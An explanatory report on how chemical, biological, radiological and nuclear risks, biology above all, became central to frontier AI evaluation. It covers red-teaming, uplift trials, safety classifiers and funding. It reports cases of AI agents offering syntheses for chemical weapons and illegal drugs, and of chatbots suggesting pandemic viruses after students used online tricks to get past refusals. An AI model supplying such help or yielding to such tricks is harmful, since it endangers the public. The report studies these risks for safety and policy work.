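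OpenAI became less open under the new system. The first card contains pages of harmful prompts with GPT-4's answers before and after safety training. Sherwood News found that OpenAI disclosed less of this kind of detail in its later 2024 releases and concentrated on the four catastrophic risks. OpenAI had spent six months on safety work before launching GPT-4, but some of its safety staff felt pressure to rush the new tests of GPT-4o to meet a May 2024 launch date, according to anonymous accounts in a story that the Sun Journal carried. CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing* reported that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 with no system card.

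The card's influence outside OpenAI is harder to establish. Model cards, which describe how a model performs and what it is suited to, had existed since 2019. OpenAI had also used outside specialists to test its image generator DALL·E 2 in 2022, but the card's subject matter was new. John Burden, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Cambridge, told Gaulkin that he had read policy papers about such dangers but had not seen a developer report on them for an actual system. Later developers therefore had a published example, though using similar headings does not prove that they followed it.

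OpenAI still uses expert testers, but now responds more strongly to what they find. For ChatGPT Agent, a 2025 product that can carry out tasks by itself, it had sixteen people with PhDs relevant to biosafety try to extract dangerous information. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI's red team plan*, they showed that the model could pull together published research on creating and modifying biological threats. Testers had found something similar in 2023, when GPT-4 gathered public but scattered information. OpenAI responded then mainly by training the model to refuse such requests and by monitoring its use. This time it set up automatic checks on all of the product's traffic and, as a precaution, rated the product "High" for biological and chemical risk, though it had no definite evidence that the product could help anyone make a weapon.

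## How did chemical weapons enter AI assessment, and where does the label CBRN come from?

None of the five lists from 2014 to 2021 named chemical weapons, but by 2025 OpenAI was assessing biology and chemistry together as one tracked category. Chemistry began to enter AI assessment with an experiment at a small drug company in 2021, the year before OpenAI recruited its GPT-4 testers. The label CBRN is much older and comes from arms control, the armed forces and emergency planning.

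### A drug-discovery model in reverse

The Swiss government's Spiez Laboratory, which works on protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, hosts a conference every two years. Scientists and disarmament specialists discuss developments in chemistry and biology that could affect the treaties banning chemical and biological weapons. For the 2021 meeting, the organisers asked Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company, to talk about how someone might misuse AI for drug discovery. The company's scientists had worked on Ebola and neurotoxins, but they later admitted that they had never considered this.

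The company had a program that proposes new molecules and scores them using other models. Normally a molecule gains points for predicted activity against a disease and loses points for predicted toxicity. Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and their colleagues changed the scoring to reward toxicity and steered the program towards molecules resembling the nerve agent VX. In less than six hours, on the company's own server, it produced 40,000 molecules that scored within the range they had set. These included VX itself and several other known chemical warfare agents, although the training data contained none of them. Many others were new, and the models predicted that some would be more lethal than any publicly known agent. Urbina found the experience "a little surreal" because the output looked so much like the company's ordinary work, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might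 Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*.

The figure of 40,000 counts molecules that scored highly on a computer, and those scores relied on predicted toxicity. The scientists made none of the molecules and did not check whether anyone could make them. They pointed out that other software could plan a synthesis and that many companies make molecules to order with few checks, but they tested neither step. They also did not study how an attacker would get ingredients, produce a useful quantity or release it. The best sign that the scores meant something is that the program generated known agents it had not seen, but this doesn't show how many of the new molecules would be as deadly as predicted.

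Urbina and his colleagues published the work in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2022, and critics soon replied. Chris von Csefalvay's *A different shade of grey* (2022) called AI-designed chemical weapons an "unreasonable spectre" and added, "as if we didn't already have enough of them". This is a good objection when applied to terrorists. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway in 1995 with sarin, a nerve agent discovered in the 1930s. The cult had money and trained chemists but still struggled to make pure sarin and to spread it, and a new molecule would not have solved either problem.

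Novelty is more useful to someone who wants to avoid detection. Governments control chemical weapons partly through lists of substances and ingredients, and Urbina and his colleagues warned that software might find ways around those lists. A state with its own chemists would be best placed to exploit this. After GPT-4's release, the Cambridge researcher John Burden told Gaulkin he thought the biggest risk at that time was a bad actor, possibly a state, using AI directly to search for harmful compounds, and that this would probably be worse than anything GPT-4 could do.

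The company's scientists also wrote that the debate about AI had covered safety, privacy, discrimination and crime, but not national and international security. They proposed controlling access to models that design molecules, as OpenAI had done with its language model GPT-3, first by putting users on a waiting list and later by filtering and monitoring the model's use.

### Language models with laboratory tools

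The drug-discovery program was a specialised tool that only a programmer with some knowledge of chemistry could have misused. In April 2023, a month after GPT-4's release, two groups of chemists described systems that took instructions in plain English. Both were agents, in which a language model chose an action, carried it out with a tool and used the result to choose the next one.

One of them, ChemCrow, connects GPT-4 to 18 tools, including a literature search, a reaction planner, a price check and a robotic laboratory run by IBM. *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* (Bran, Cox and colleagues, 2023) reports that ChemCrow planned and made an insect repellent and three catalysts. When the robot's software rejected a procedure, ChemCrow adjusted it until it was valid.

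They also compared ChemCrow with GPT-4 without tools on 14 tasks. Expert chemists preferred ChemCrow, especially on the harder tasks. But when GPT-4 did the grading, it scored the answers produced without tools higher, because they were fluent and looked complete, even though they contained errors. A developer in 2023 therefore could not safely have relied on a model to grade a chemistry test, which supports OpenAI's argument for paying specialists.

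ChemCrow's makers built in a check against misuse but did not test whether people could misuse it. When a user asks how to make a substance, the program looks for it on the lists of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the treaty banning chemical weapons, and of the Australia Group, a set of governments that coordinate export controls. If it finds a match, it stops. The 2024 journal version of *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* adds a warning for molecules that resemble a listed one. In that version, the team also writes that extensive safeguards were not yet essential, because ChemCrow's risks were similar to those of using its open-source tools separately.

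The other group, at Carnegie Mellon University, did run a misuse test. Its paper, *Emergent autonomous scientific research capabilities of large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and Gomes, 2023), describes an agent that could search the web, write code and operate laboratory equipment. The agent designed and ran two standard reactions. When it used the wrong name for a piece of equipment, it looked up the manual and corrected its code.

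Boiko and his colleagues then asked the agent to make illegal drugs and known chemical weapons, without carrying out any of the experiments. For four of the 11 prompts, it offered a synthesis and began looking up how to run it. It refused the other seven, five only after searching the web for more information and two, heroin and mustard gas, on the name alone. The researchers called the 36% success rate alarming, but they were more worried about the five late refusals, because a user might avoid them by disguising the names or falsely claiming to have a licence.

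The test was small, and its prompts were not a random sample. The standard 95% confidence interval for a rate of four out of 11 is about 15% to 65%. The test measured whether the agent would try, and nobody checked whether its plans would have worked. The agent had made mistakes even with harmless substances, such as leaving out part of the molecule when it planned a synthesis of the sweetener aspartame.

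Both groups relied on lists or familiar names to catch dangerous requests. Boiko and colleagues warned that their agent would be worse at recognising unfamiliar compounds, the gap that the drug-discovery experiment had exposed a year earlier. They cited that experiment among their reasons for concern and called on OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other large developers to put guardrails in place. Their paper, *Autonomous chemical research with large language models*, appeared in *Nature* in December 2023. By then they had moved the misuse test to a supplement, and they planned to withhold the full code and prompts until the United States regulated AI and its use in science.

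Andrew White, who co-wrote the ChemCrow paper, was also paid by OpenAI to try to make GPT-4 "do something bad", according to the University of Rochester's *GPT-4 Is Here* (2023). OpenAI's system card describes an unnamed tester who attached tools to GPT-4. ChemCrow has counterparts to all of those tools, which makes it more likely that White was the tester. In the same month as the ChemCrow paper, he also co-wrote a paper on censoring chemical data to reduce the risk of misuse.

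There is no sign that Boiko's group tested GPT-4 for OpenAI, but they wrote that GPT-4's results inspired their system, and they mentioned the chemistry example in OpenAI's technical report. So OpenAI's account of the model's abilities, published partly as a warning, encouraged them to build something similar.

OpenAI had already recruited chemists in 2022, before these two papers appeared, so the papers can't be why it tested for chemical weapons, but they did give other developers a concrete reason to worry. Most testers who spoke to Murgia were concerned about connecting language models to outside sources of knowledge, and the two chemistry agents were among the first public examples of what connected models could do in a laboratory.

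### From weapons of mass destruction to CBRN

Governments had grouped chemical weapons with biological, radiological and nuclear ones long before anyone assessed frontier AI. In August 1948 a United Nations commission on conventional armaments had to settle which weapons fell outside its remit. It defined weapons of mass destruction as atomic explosives, weapons using radioactive material, lethal chemical and biological weapons, and any future weapon with comparable destructive effect. This definition already included all four types of weapon in today's CBRN label, and it began partly as a way to divide work between committees.

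Armed forces grouped these weapons for a more practical reason. Soldiers need similar protection against radioactive dust, germs and poison gas, including masks, sealed suits, detectors and decontamination. The label "atomic, biological and chemical" (ABC) gave way to "nuclear, biological and chemical" (NBC), which survives in the Swiss laboratory's official English name, the Federal Institute for NBC-Protection. A suit protects against contact with the material regardless of the attacker's aims or how hard the weapon was to make.

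The R, for radiological, spread after the attacks of September 2001. Letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States that autumn, and officials also feared a "dirty bomb", which uses ordinary explosives to scatter radioactive material. Planners separated radiological from nuclear threats because a terrorist group that could never build a nuclear weapon might be able to build a dirty bomb, and CBRN largely replaced NBC. Emergency services often add an E for explosives, making CBRNE, because the same crews respond to bombs.

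UN Security Council Resolution 1540, passed in 2004, requires every state to refuse support to non-state actors trying to get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to control the materials that such weapons need. It made terrorists and smugglers a standard concern of arms control, which until then had mostly dealt with states. The resolution doesn't mention radiological weapons.

OpenAI adopted much of this language in 2023. Its GPT-4 weapons tests used NATO's definition of proliferation, which refers to three treaties, on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Radiological weapons have no equivalent treaty. OpenAI expected GPT-4 to help individuals and non-state actors most, largely the same people that Resolution 1540 was meant to stop.

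### How the label shaped AI lists

The four types did not all appear in every list, as the table shows.

| Text | Date | Biological | Chemical | Radiological | Nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN definition of weapons of mass destruction | 1948 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Security Council Resolution 1540 | 2004 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| GPT-4 system card | March 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
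| Voluntary commitments to the White House | July 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework | December 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI's second Preparedness Framework | April 2025 | Tracked | Tracked | Research list | Research list |

In the July 2023 commitments to the White House, seven AI companies promised to test for "bio, chemical, and radiological risks", including the ways in which a model could make weapons easier to develop, design, acquire or use. Unusually, the list left out nuclear weapons, and the White House gave no reason. It may have thought that a model could do little to help anyone build one, or that companies should not be testing this themselves. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued that October, covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

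OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework used CBRN as a heading, but its examples for the "High" and "Critical" levels were both biological. The "High" example involved someone who had taken an introductory biology course, and the "Critical" example involved a new agent as dangerous as the worst on the US government's list of biological threats. xAI also treated the four areas unevenly. Its *Grok 4 model card* (2025) described safeguards against requests that make CBRN or cyber weapons easier to develop, but the numerical limit in xAI's safety policy covers only biology and chemistry.

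The label probably kept some subjects on the agenda that developers would otherwise have skipped. GPT-4's testers asked about radiological devices and found that the model repeated popular misconceptions about radioactivity. Nobody had shown that language models posed a particular danger in this area, but radiological weapons were one of the four "dual-use domains" that OpenAI had decided to examine. The label also set the limits of the subject. The heading in the system card includes conventional weapons, but OpenAI explains in a footnote that it concentrated on unconventional ones, even though a model could also help with small arms. No major developer adopted the E, for explosives, from CBRNE in its standard heading.

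### Nuclear and radiological risk

Private companies have difficulty testing AI models for knowledge of nuclear weapons. Under the US Atomic Energy Act, information about nuclear weapon design is secret by default, even if the person who worked it out never saw a government document. A company without clearance therefore cannot write a full set of test questions or check the answers.

OpenAI ran into this problem with o1, a model it released in late 2024. It tested the model on nuclear and radiological questions using only unclassified information, and acknowledged in the system card that this limited what it could learn about some critical steps in making a weapon. It wrote that a complete evaluation would need help from the US Department of Energy, whose National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) looks after the country's nuclear weapons. This difficulty may be one reason OpenAI later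 moved these threats to its research list, the second tier of its framework.

Anthropic went to the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which has tested its models for nuclear and radiological risks since 2024. The two have also worked with national laboratories on a classifier, a program that separates harmless conversations from worrying ones. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that the classifier was right 96% of the time in preliminary tests and that the company had begun using it on its chatbot, Claude. The sorting is difficult because students, doctors and energy engineers ask about many of the same things as someone planning a weapon.

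The drawback of this arrangement is secrecy. Anthropic itself sees only summary measures and guidance, and it does not publish the NNSA's results. Outside readers can learn that somebody qualified has examined the model, but not what they asked or how the model performed. By comparison, developers usually publish at least the scores from biology tests.

### What the grouping helps with and what it hides

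The shared label "CBRN" let developers borrow existing definitions, treaty lists and experts. ChemCrow's check, for example, uses official lists of controlled chemicals, which a research group or company can download and use the same day. Similar safeguards also work across all four areas, since a developer can train a model to refuse requests and can monitor conversations about either germs or gases. A lawmaker who writes "CBRN" also doesn't have to guess which of the four areas a future model will help with.

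But the four differ in ways that matter a great deal for what a language model can add:

- A nuclear weapon needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Producing either takes large industrial plants, which almost always belong to states, and no amount of advice from a model replaces them. A single weapon can kill tens of thousands of people or more.
- A radiological weapon needs much less expertise, because hospitals and industry already use strong radioactive sources. It would usually kill few people and cause mostly contamination, fear and expense. In Goiânia, Brazil, in 1987, scavengers broke open an abandoned radiotherapy machine, and four people died.
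- A chemical weapon needs skill in synthesis and ingredients that often have ordinary commercial uses. The harm depends heavily on the quantity released, so an attack that kills thousands would take production on a large scale.
- A biological weapon can start from a very small amount of material, because the organism reproduces. If it is contagious, it spreads beyond the place of the attack. Much of the difficulty lies in laboratory skill.

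Lack of knowledge is therefore a bigger part of the obstacle in biology and chemistry than in nuclear weapons, so a model that explains and troubleshoots is more useful to an attacker in those two fields. This supports OpenAI's decision to split the group. Biology and chemistry probably should not automatically share a threshold either, because the worst biological attack could be far larger than the worst chemical attack a small group could carry out.

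Chemistry is often on the list because biology is, but it gets less testing. In the system card for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025), Anthropic reported that it did not run its own chemical evaluations because it was prioritizing biology. It ran biological tests itself and left nuclear and radiological ones to the NNSA. Its policy at the time grouped all four types of weapon under the same thresholds, so its decision about all four rested mainly on evidence about biology.

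## How did AI-enabled bioweapons become the headline risk in 2023?

Anthropic prioritized biology over chemistry in its 2025 tests, but biology had become more prominent than almost every other AI danger two years earlier. At the start of 2023, few people outside AI and biosecurity circles connected chatbots with biological weapons. By December, the US vice-president had warned about AI-enabled bioweapons in a speech, and they had been a main subject at a Senate hearing. Nobody had yet published a controlled test of whether a chatbot helped a would-be attacker more than a search engine did.

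### A briefing at the White House

In the spring of 2023 Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, went to the White House grounds to brief officials on how AI could teach people to make dangerous viruses. He brought a black box slightly bigger than a Rubik's Cube. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024), the box held a dozen test tubes of ingredients that could have caused a pandemic if someone had assembled them correctly, and a chatbot had given him the recipe.

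Casagrande's box showed that a chatbot could name the ingredients and that a specialist could obtain them, but it did not show that a novice could assemble them or that he could not have found the recipe in a library.

Casagrande ran Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity firm that had been testing language models since February, at first for Anthropic. He later described this work to the Senate in *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande* (2023). His staff wrote several dozen questions covering every stage of making and using a biological weapon. They asked each one at least ten times because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. The models often made mistakes or invented facts, but they answered almost every question correctly at least some of the time and got some critical ones right nearly every time.

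Gryphon also tested versions that simulated the models of several months or a year earlier, using more than a dozen questions asked 10,000 times, and the older versions did significantly worse. Casagrande concluded that a study done a year earlier would probably have found little risk, and that models that could truly help an attacker might exist by the following year. This was the best evidence for worrying about future models because it measured a trend. But the trend was in answering questions, and nobody knew how many more correct answers would make an attack more likely.

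### The classroom exercise at MIT

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, June 2023) described an exercise in a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The idea came from Kevin Esvelt, a biologist who had already warned that thousands of people might one day be able to start a pandemic. Students without a scientific background and some instructors formed three groups of three or four. Anyone with graduate training in the sciences did not take part.

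The groups had one hour to find out whether chatbots would help a non-expert cause a pandemic. Each group shared one computer with access to GPT-4 (for up to 25 questions), GPT-3.5, Bing, Bard and several other models, including the open-source FreedomGPT. At the end, the groups reported what they had learned.

The chatbots suggested four viruses that might cause a pandemic and outlined how someone might obtain them. They pointed out weaknesses in commercial suppliers' checks and suggested that a person without laboratory skills could pay others to do the work. Two groups used tricks they had found online to get past occasional refusals, while the third met no refusals.

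Soice and colleagues concluded that once scientists credibly identify a virus that could cause a pandemic, language models will put it within reach of many people, including those with little laboratory experience. That was a strong claim to base on an hour's work by about ten people. The researchers described the work as a qualitative classroom exercise, not a rigorous experiment. They also acknowledged that none of the four viruses was especially likely to cause a deliberate pandemic, and that the chatbots had overlooked an important requirement for making one of the viruses.

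The exercise had no control group without chatbots, and students could also search the internet on their own devices, so nobody can tell how much the chatbots added. The students had previously heard experts talk about deliberate pandemics, which may have helped them ask good questions. A similar group with only a search engine might have found much the same material, because the chatbots pointed to published instructions that an expert would also have picked.

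*Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), published the same month, also left open whether current models taught dual-use subjects better than search engines did. Chatbots had some advantages in principle, because they could combine many sources, explain them at a beginner's level and raise points the user had not known to ask about.

The exercise also helped link biology to the testing of AI models. Soice and colleagues recommended that independent specialists evaluate every new model larger than GPT-3 before the public got access. They also wanted developers to remove the riskiest papers from training data, and estimated that these made up less than 1% of the publications in PubMed, a biomedical research database.

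### Anthropic's warning to the Senate

On 25 July 2023 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that the risks of AI fell into three periods (U.S. Senate, *Oversight of A.I*, 2024). He said bias, loss of privacy and misinformation were already here. Misuse of models that were good at science and engineering would come next, and later, models acting on their own might threaten humanity. He focused his opening remarks on the middle period, which he said had "an alarming combination of imminence and severity", and specifically on biology.

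Amodei told the senators that some steps in making a biological weapon depend on knowledge that isn't on Google or in textbooks. He said AI models could already supply some of it, though incompletely and unreliably. If progress continued, he saw a substantial risk that within two or three years they would supply all the missing pieces and let many more people carry out large attacks. He named 2025 and 2026 as the years to prepare for, with some chance of 2024. He also said Anthropic had briefed US officials, all of whom found the results disquieting.

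The next day, Anthropic published *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), for which biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours over six months probing a version of its model without the usual monitoring. The model sometimes gave accurate, detailed, expert-level answers. This was rare in most areas but more frequent in others, and larger models did better. Anthropic thought that models without safeguards could help an attacker more than the internet alone, but that the effect was "likely small today". It listed a comparison with a search engine among the experiments it still had to run.

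Amodei had also told the senators that the signs of danger were only beginning to appear, but his forecast drew more attention. Reuters, for example, titled its report *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack*. Some senators had already been thinking about the subject. The subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, mentioned pandemic-grade viruses in his opening statement, before any witness spoke.

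Officials heard the warning from several sources, but much of it came from Gryphon and its client, Anthropic. Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* (2023) reports that Anthropic hired Gryphon for the 150 hours of testing. Amodei's testimony, Anthropic's post and much of Casagrande's statement therefore describe the same work, and the White House briefing probably drew on it too.

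### What senators heard in December

In November, Vice President Kamala Harris warned that "AI-formulated bioweapons" could endanger millions of lives. On 6 December, the Senate held the eighth of its AI Insight Forums, a series of discussions with invited experts. Its subject was "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios" (MIRI, 2023).

Casagrande wrote in his statement that the abilities of current models had surprised and dismayed him. He also called it a major shortcoming that nobody had run a comparison large enough to establish how much the models could help someone misuse biology.

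Alexander Titus, a University of Southern California scientist who had led biotechnology work at the US Defense Department, made the same point more forcefully in *Written statement of Alexander J. Titus* (Titus, 2023). He had asked several red teams how much of what the models told them was already on the internet, and to his knowledge nobody had checked. He warned senators that ignoring a real danger could be disastrous, but that needless limits on AI in biology could delay new medicines and lead to deaths.

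When biology became the leading concern, the public evidence consisted of experts' judgments that the models gave good answers, signs that newer and larger models gave better ones, and a classroom exercise without a control group. OpenAI had also compared GPT-4 with search engines for its system card, but specialists had done the searching. None of this showed that a novice would get further with a chatbot than without one. The case for putting biology first depended instead on how many people an attack could kill and how fast the models were improving.

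### The first controlled tests

RAND, an American research organisation, released the final results of the first major comparison in January 2024. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) cites the availability of AI to individuals and groups outside any government as one reason for concern. RAND recruited 45 people with varying knowledge of biology and language models to play the attackers in teams of three.

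Each team planned an attack on paper in one of four scenarios. Members could each work up to 80 hours over seven weeks. Every team could use the internet. Two teams in each scenario also had a chatbot, each a different one, according to Walsh (2024) in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

The teams with chatbots did not score significantly higher. The forum post *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs on viability of bioterrorism* notes that graders found none of the plans viable and rated them all between "untenable" and "problematic". RAND concluded that existing models "did not measurably change the risk" of an attack. Walsh thought this conclusion might overstate the result, because the teams had only written plans.

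The study was also small for its purpose. With 15 teams spread over four scenarios and different tools, one unusually able member could change the outcome, and RAND acknowledged that the results were sensitive to who was in each team. In December, Casagrande, whose firm worked on the study, told the Senate forum about a preliminary finding that teams with a model had planned the operational side of an attack significantly better, though not the scientific side. The final analysis found no significant difference.

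OpenAI's larger trial, also published that January, recruited 50 people with doctorates in biology and 50 students. Some had only the internet, while others also had GPT-4. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, participants with GPT-4 scored higher on average, by 0.88 points among the experts and 0.25 among the students. Neither difference was statistically significant, so chance could plausibly explain either one. The trial is stronger evidence against a large effect on this kind of task than against a modest one.

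Both studies measured what people could find out and write down. OpenAI noted that it had not tested whether anyone could physically make a biological threat. In the spring, Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from its Claude 3 model without giving enough detail for outsiders to judge whether the effect was real.

### The critics' case

In December 2024, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues published the most thorough criticism, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*. They examined two ways AI might add to the danger: language models could help someone find information and plan, and specialised biological models could help design something new.

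They argued that language models should be judged by how much they help an attacker beyond what the internet alone provides, and that no study using this measure had found a clear effect. They also pointed out that getting information is only an early step in an attack. An attacker must still obtain materials, do difficult laboratory work and release the result successfully, and nobody had studied how help with information affected these later steps. If most attackers would fail in the laboratory anyway, better planning might hardly change the number of attacks.

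They thought specialised models were weaker tools than many people supposed, because the models' predictions often fail outside simulations and training data is scarce and expensive. Using the models also takes expertise, so the danger comes mainly from states and other sophisticated groups. They wanted developers and governments to study the whole path to an attack, and to concentrate on models built or trained for biology rather than on all general-purpose models.

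Some biosecurity scholars had raised similar doubts during the publicity in 2023. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University, who has interviewed former weapons scientists from the United States and the Soviet Union, told Semafor that each stage needs different, highly trained specialists. Much of their knowledge is tacit, meaning that they learned it by doing the job and find it hard to put into words. Michael Montague of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security said that even virologists can't reliably predict how a new strain will affect a population. Semafor's reporter found that AI researchers who wrote about the risk rarely mentioned these arguments.

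Peppin and colleagues called the danger a future risk and thought it would be irresponsible to dismiss it. Three of the 13 authors worked at Cohere, the only company in METR's comparison of twelve safety policies whose policy did not cover biology. Cohere therefore stood to gain from the paper's conclusion, just as Anthropic could gain from a reputation for taking the danger seriously, but Peppin and colleagues accurately described the findings of the studies they reviewed.

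They also questioned the independence of the RAND and OpenAI studies, since Gryphon had been involved in both. Its involvement probably didn't inflate the results, because neither study found a significant effect even though Gryphon's Casagrande was among the people most worried about the risk.

One of their figures can support either side. They cited estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the skills and access to materials needed for an attack, and presented this as a barrier. One of those estimates came from Esvelt, who worried that thousands of people might soon be able to start a pandemic. The first reading is about how much a chatbot adds to an ordinary person's abilities, and the second is about how many people could do great harm if they chose to.

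### What changed in 2025

The models improved, as Casagrande had predicted. SecureBio, the nonprofit Esvelt belonged to, built a test on how to solve problems in virology experiments. According to Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), its Claude models went from doing worse than leading experts on this test to comfortably beating them within a year. The experts had answered questions only in their own specialities, which made their scores harder to beat.

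Anthropic's planning trials also began to show clearer effects. Early in 2025, Anthropic's *Strategic warning for AI risk* reported that a model had given novices some help, but that even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. In later trials, participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had the internet, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans, and those written with Claude Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as the internet-only group's and contained far fewer critical failures.

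Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter protections, which it calls AI Safety Level 3. They include classifiers that monitor conversations and block a narrow class of dangerous answers. The company called this a precaution. It could no longer confidently rule out that Opus 4 could help people with basic scientific training make a weapon, but it had not concluded that the model could do so. OpenAI applied similar reasoning two months later when it treated ChatGPT Agent as "High" risk.

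In its reply to sceptics that September, Anthropic conceded that an AI-assisted biological attack was improbable. It gave biology priority because a virus could spread far beyond its first victims, and because cheaper equipment and materials had weakened some of the obstacles that used to stop attackers. It also argued that a chatbot, unlike a website, can help a novice who lacks tacit knowledge when an unfamiliar procedure goes wrong.

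The sceptics' strongest point was still that nobody had shown that AI made a difference in a laboratory. Anthropic had tested this in 2024 with eight people doing basic procedures, and found no sign that AI helped. But everyone did surprisingly well, including those without AI, so tacit knowledge may have been less of an obstacle than critics believed. *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024) reported that researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico were assessing how well GPT-4o could help people with standard laboratory tasks. A larger trial followed in the summer of 2025.

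### Novices in a real laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues reported the trial in February 2026 in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that works to prevent pandemics, funded it. The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. Over eight weeks, they worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions on five harmless tasks that together stood in for producing a virus.

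The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with no safety classifiers running. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone received safety training and a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to work out which materials they needed. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

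The main measure was whether a participant completed all three central tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). Because so few succeeded, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates is wide, from 0.24 to 2.62. AI might have cut the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubled it.

Before the trial, the researchers expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to succeed, while outside experts and forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. Because the actual success rates were so low, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

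Other measures favoured AI slightly. In the task of growing human cells, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference that just missed the usual standard of significance. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers combined the evidence from all five tasks in a statistical model, which estimated that AI makes success in a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range for this figure, from 0.74 to 2.62, includes 1, which would mean AI has no effect.

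The results support parts of both arguments. More than half of the people without AI learned to keep human cells alive, a task the researchers had expected to be hard because it relies on tacit knowledge. Yet over 90% of each group failed to complete the central tasks, even though they were given the equipment and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because it helps to watch someone handle cells when learning to do it. The models also made mistakes that novices would struggle to notice, such as recommending the wrong materials for one task.

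Hong and colleagues warned against treating their figures as an estimate of the worst case. Participants had only four hours of training in using language models, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to ask what had gone wrong. Someone more skilled with the models might have benefited more from them, though participants who used them more did not do better in the cell task. But a real attacker would have to find a laboratory and materials and carry out all the steps as one project, which nobody in the trial had to do.

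The trial is the best public evidence on whether chatbots help novices with laboratory work, but it did not settle whether developers should keep their safeguards. Peppin and colleagues wanted evidence that AI adds to the danger before governments built policy around it, whereas Anthropic adds protections when it can no longer rule the danger out. A trial with nine successes can't rule out much. It also took eight weeks to run and another six months to publish, by which time developers had released newer models. Developers therefore have to judge new models mainly by question scores and written plans, and Hong and colleagues found reason to think that such tests overstate how much a model helps a novice in the laboratory.

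## What part did biosecurity funders and expert networks play?

Open Philanthropy had been funding biosecurity research, training and advocacy for about seven years when biology became the most prominent AI risk in 2023. The American grantmaker, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, mostly gives away the money of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to Coefficient Giving (2025), the couple has so far given more than $4 billion to causes ranging from malaria to farm animals.

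Critics have argued that this money explains much of Washington's interest in catastrophic AI risks. For biology, the argument could mean three things, each of which needs its own evidence. The money may have paid to train and employ the experts whom companies and officials consulted. It may have led those people to put biology ahead of other dangers. Or it may have won biology more attention than the danger deserved.

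### The grants

The largest early recipient was the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a think tank founded in 1998 that works on epidemics and biological attacks. Open Philanthropy awarded it $16 million over three years in January 2017, almost six years before ChatGPT's release. According to Open Philanthropy's *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security — Biosecurity, Global Health Security* (2017), hardly anyone was working on biological disasters of global scale, and there was little independent policy research on biosecurity in general. The centre relied largely on government grants and contracts, which limited its independence. Open Philanthropy expected the grant to raise the centre's annual budget from $5.3 million to about $8 million.

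The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's 2017 announcement, *Open Philanthropy Project Awards $16 Million to Center for Health Security*, mentions work on how new technologies could reduce or increase biological risks.

Another regular recipient was the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington nonprofit. In 2017 Open Philanthropy described NTI's concerns as nuclear, chemical, biological, radiological and cyber weapons, which is close to the weapons half of today's AI list. These are the main biosecurity grants from before 2023:

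| Date | Recipient | Amount | Main purpose | Listed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | Johns Hopkins centre | $2.7 million | Training new biosecurity leaders | Open Philanthropy |
| January 2017 | Johns Hopkins centre | $16 million | General support, global biological risks | Open Philanthropy |
| October 2017 | NTI | $6 million | Biosecurity programme | Open Philanthropy |
| November 2018 | NTI | $1.9 million | Preventing biological catastrophes | NTI |
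| September 2019 | Johns Hopkins centre | $20.2 million | Policy research, advocacy, training | Open Philanthropy |
| February 2020 | NTI | $8 million | Biosecurity, pandemic preparedness | Open Philanthropy |
| November 2022 | SecureBio | $1.4 million | Reducing risks from advanced biotechnology | Open Philanthropy |

These come to about $56 million. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown Center for Global Health Science and Security — General Support (2017)* (2017) records a further $3.5 million for a university centre in Washington, bringing the sum to nearly $60 million. The true total is higher because NTI, for example, received more support in December 2021.

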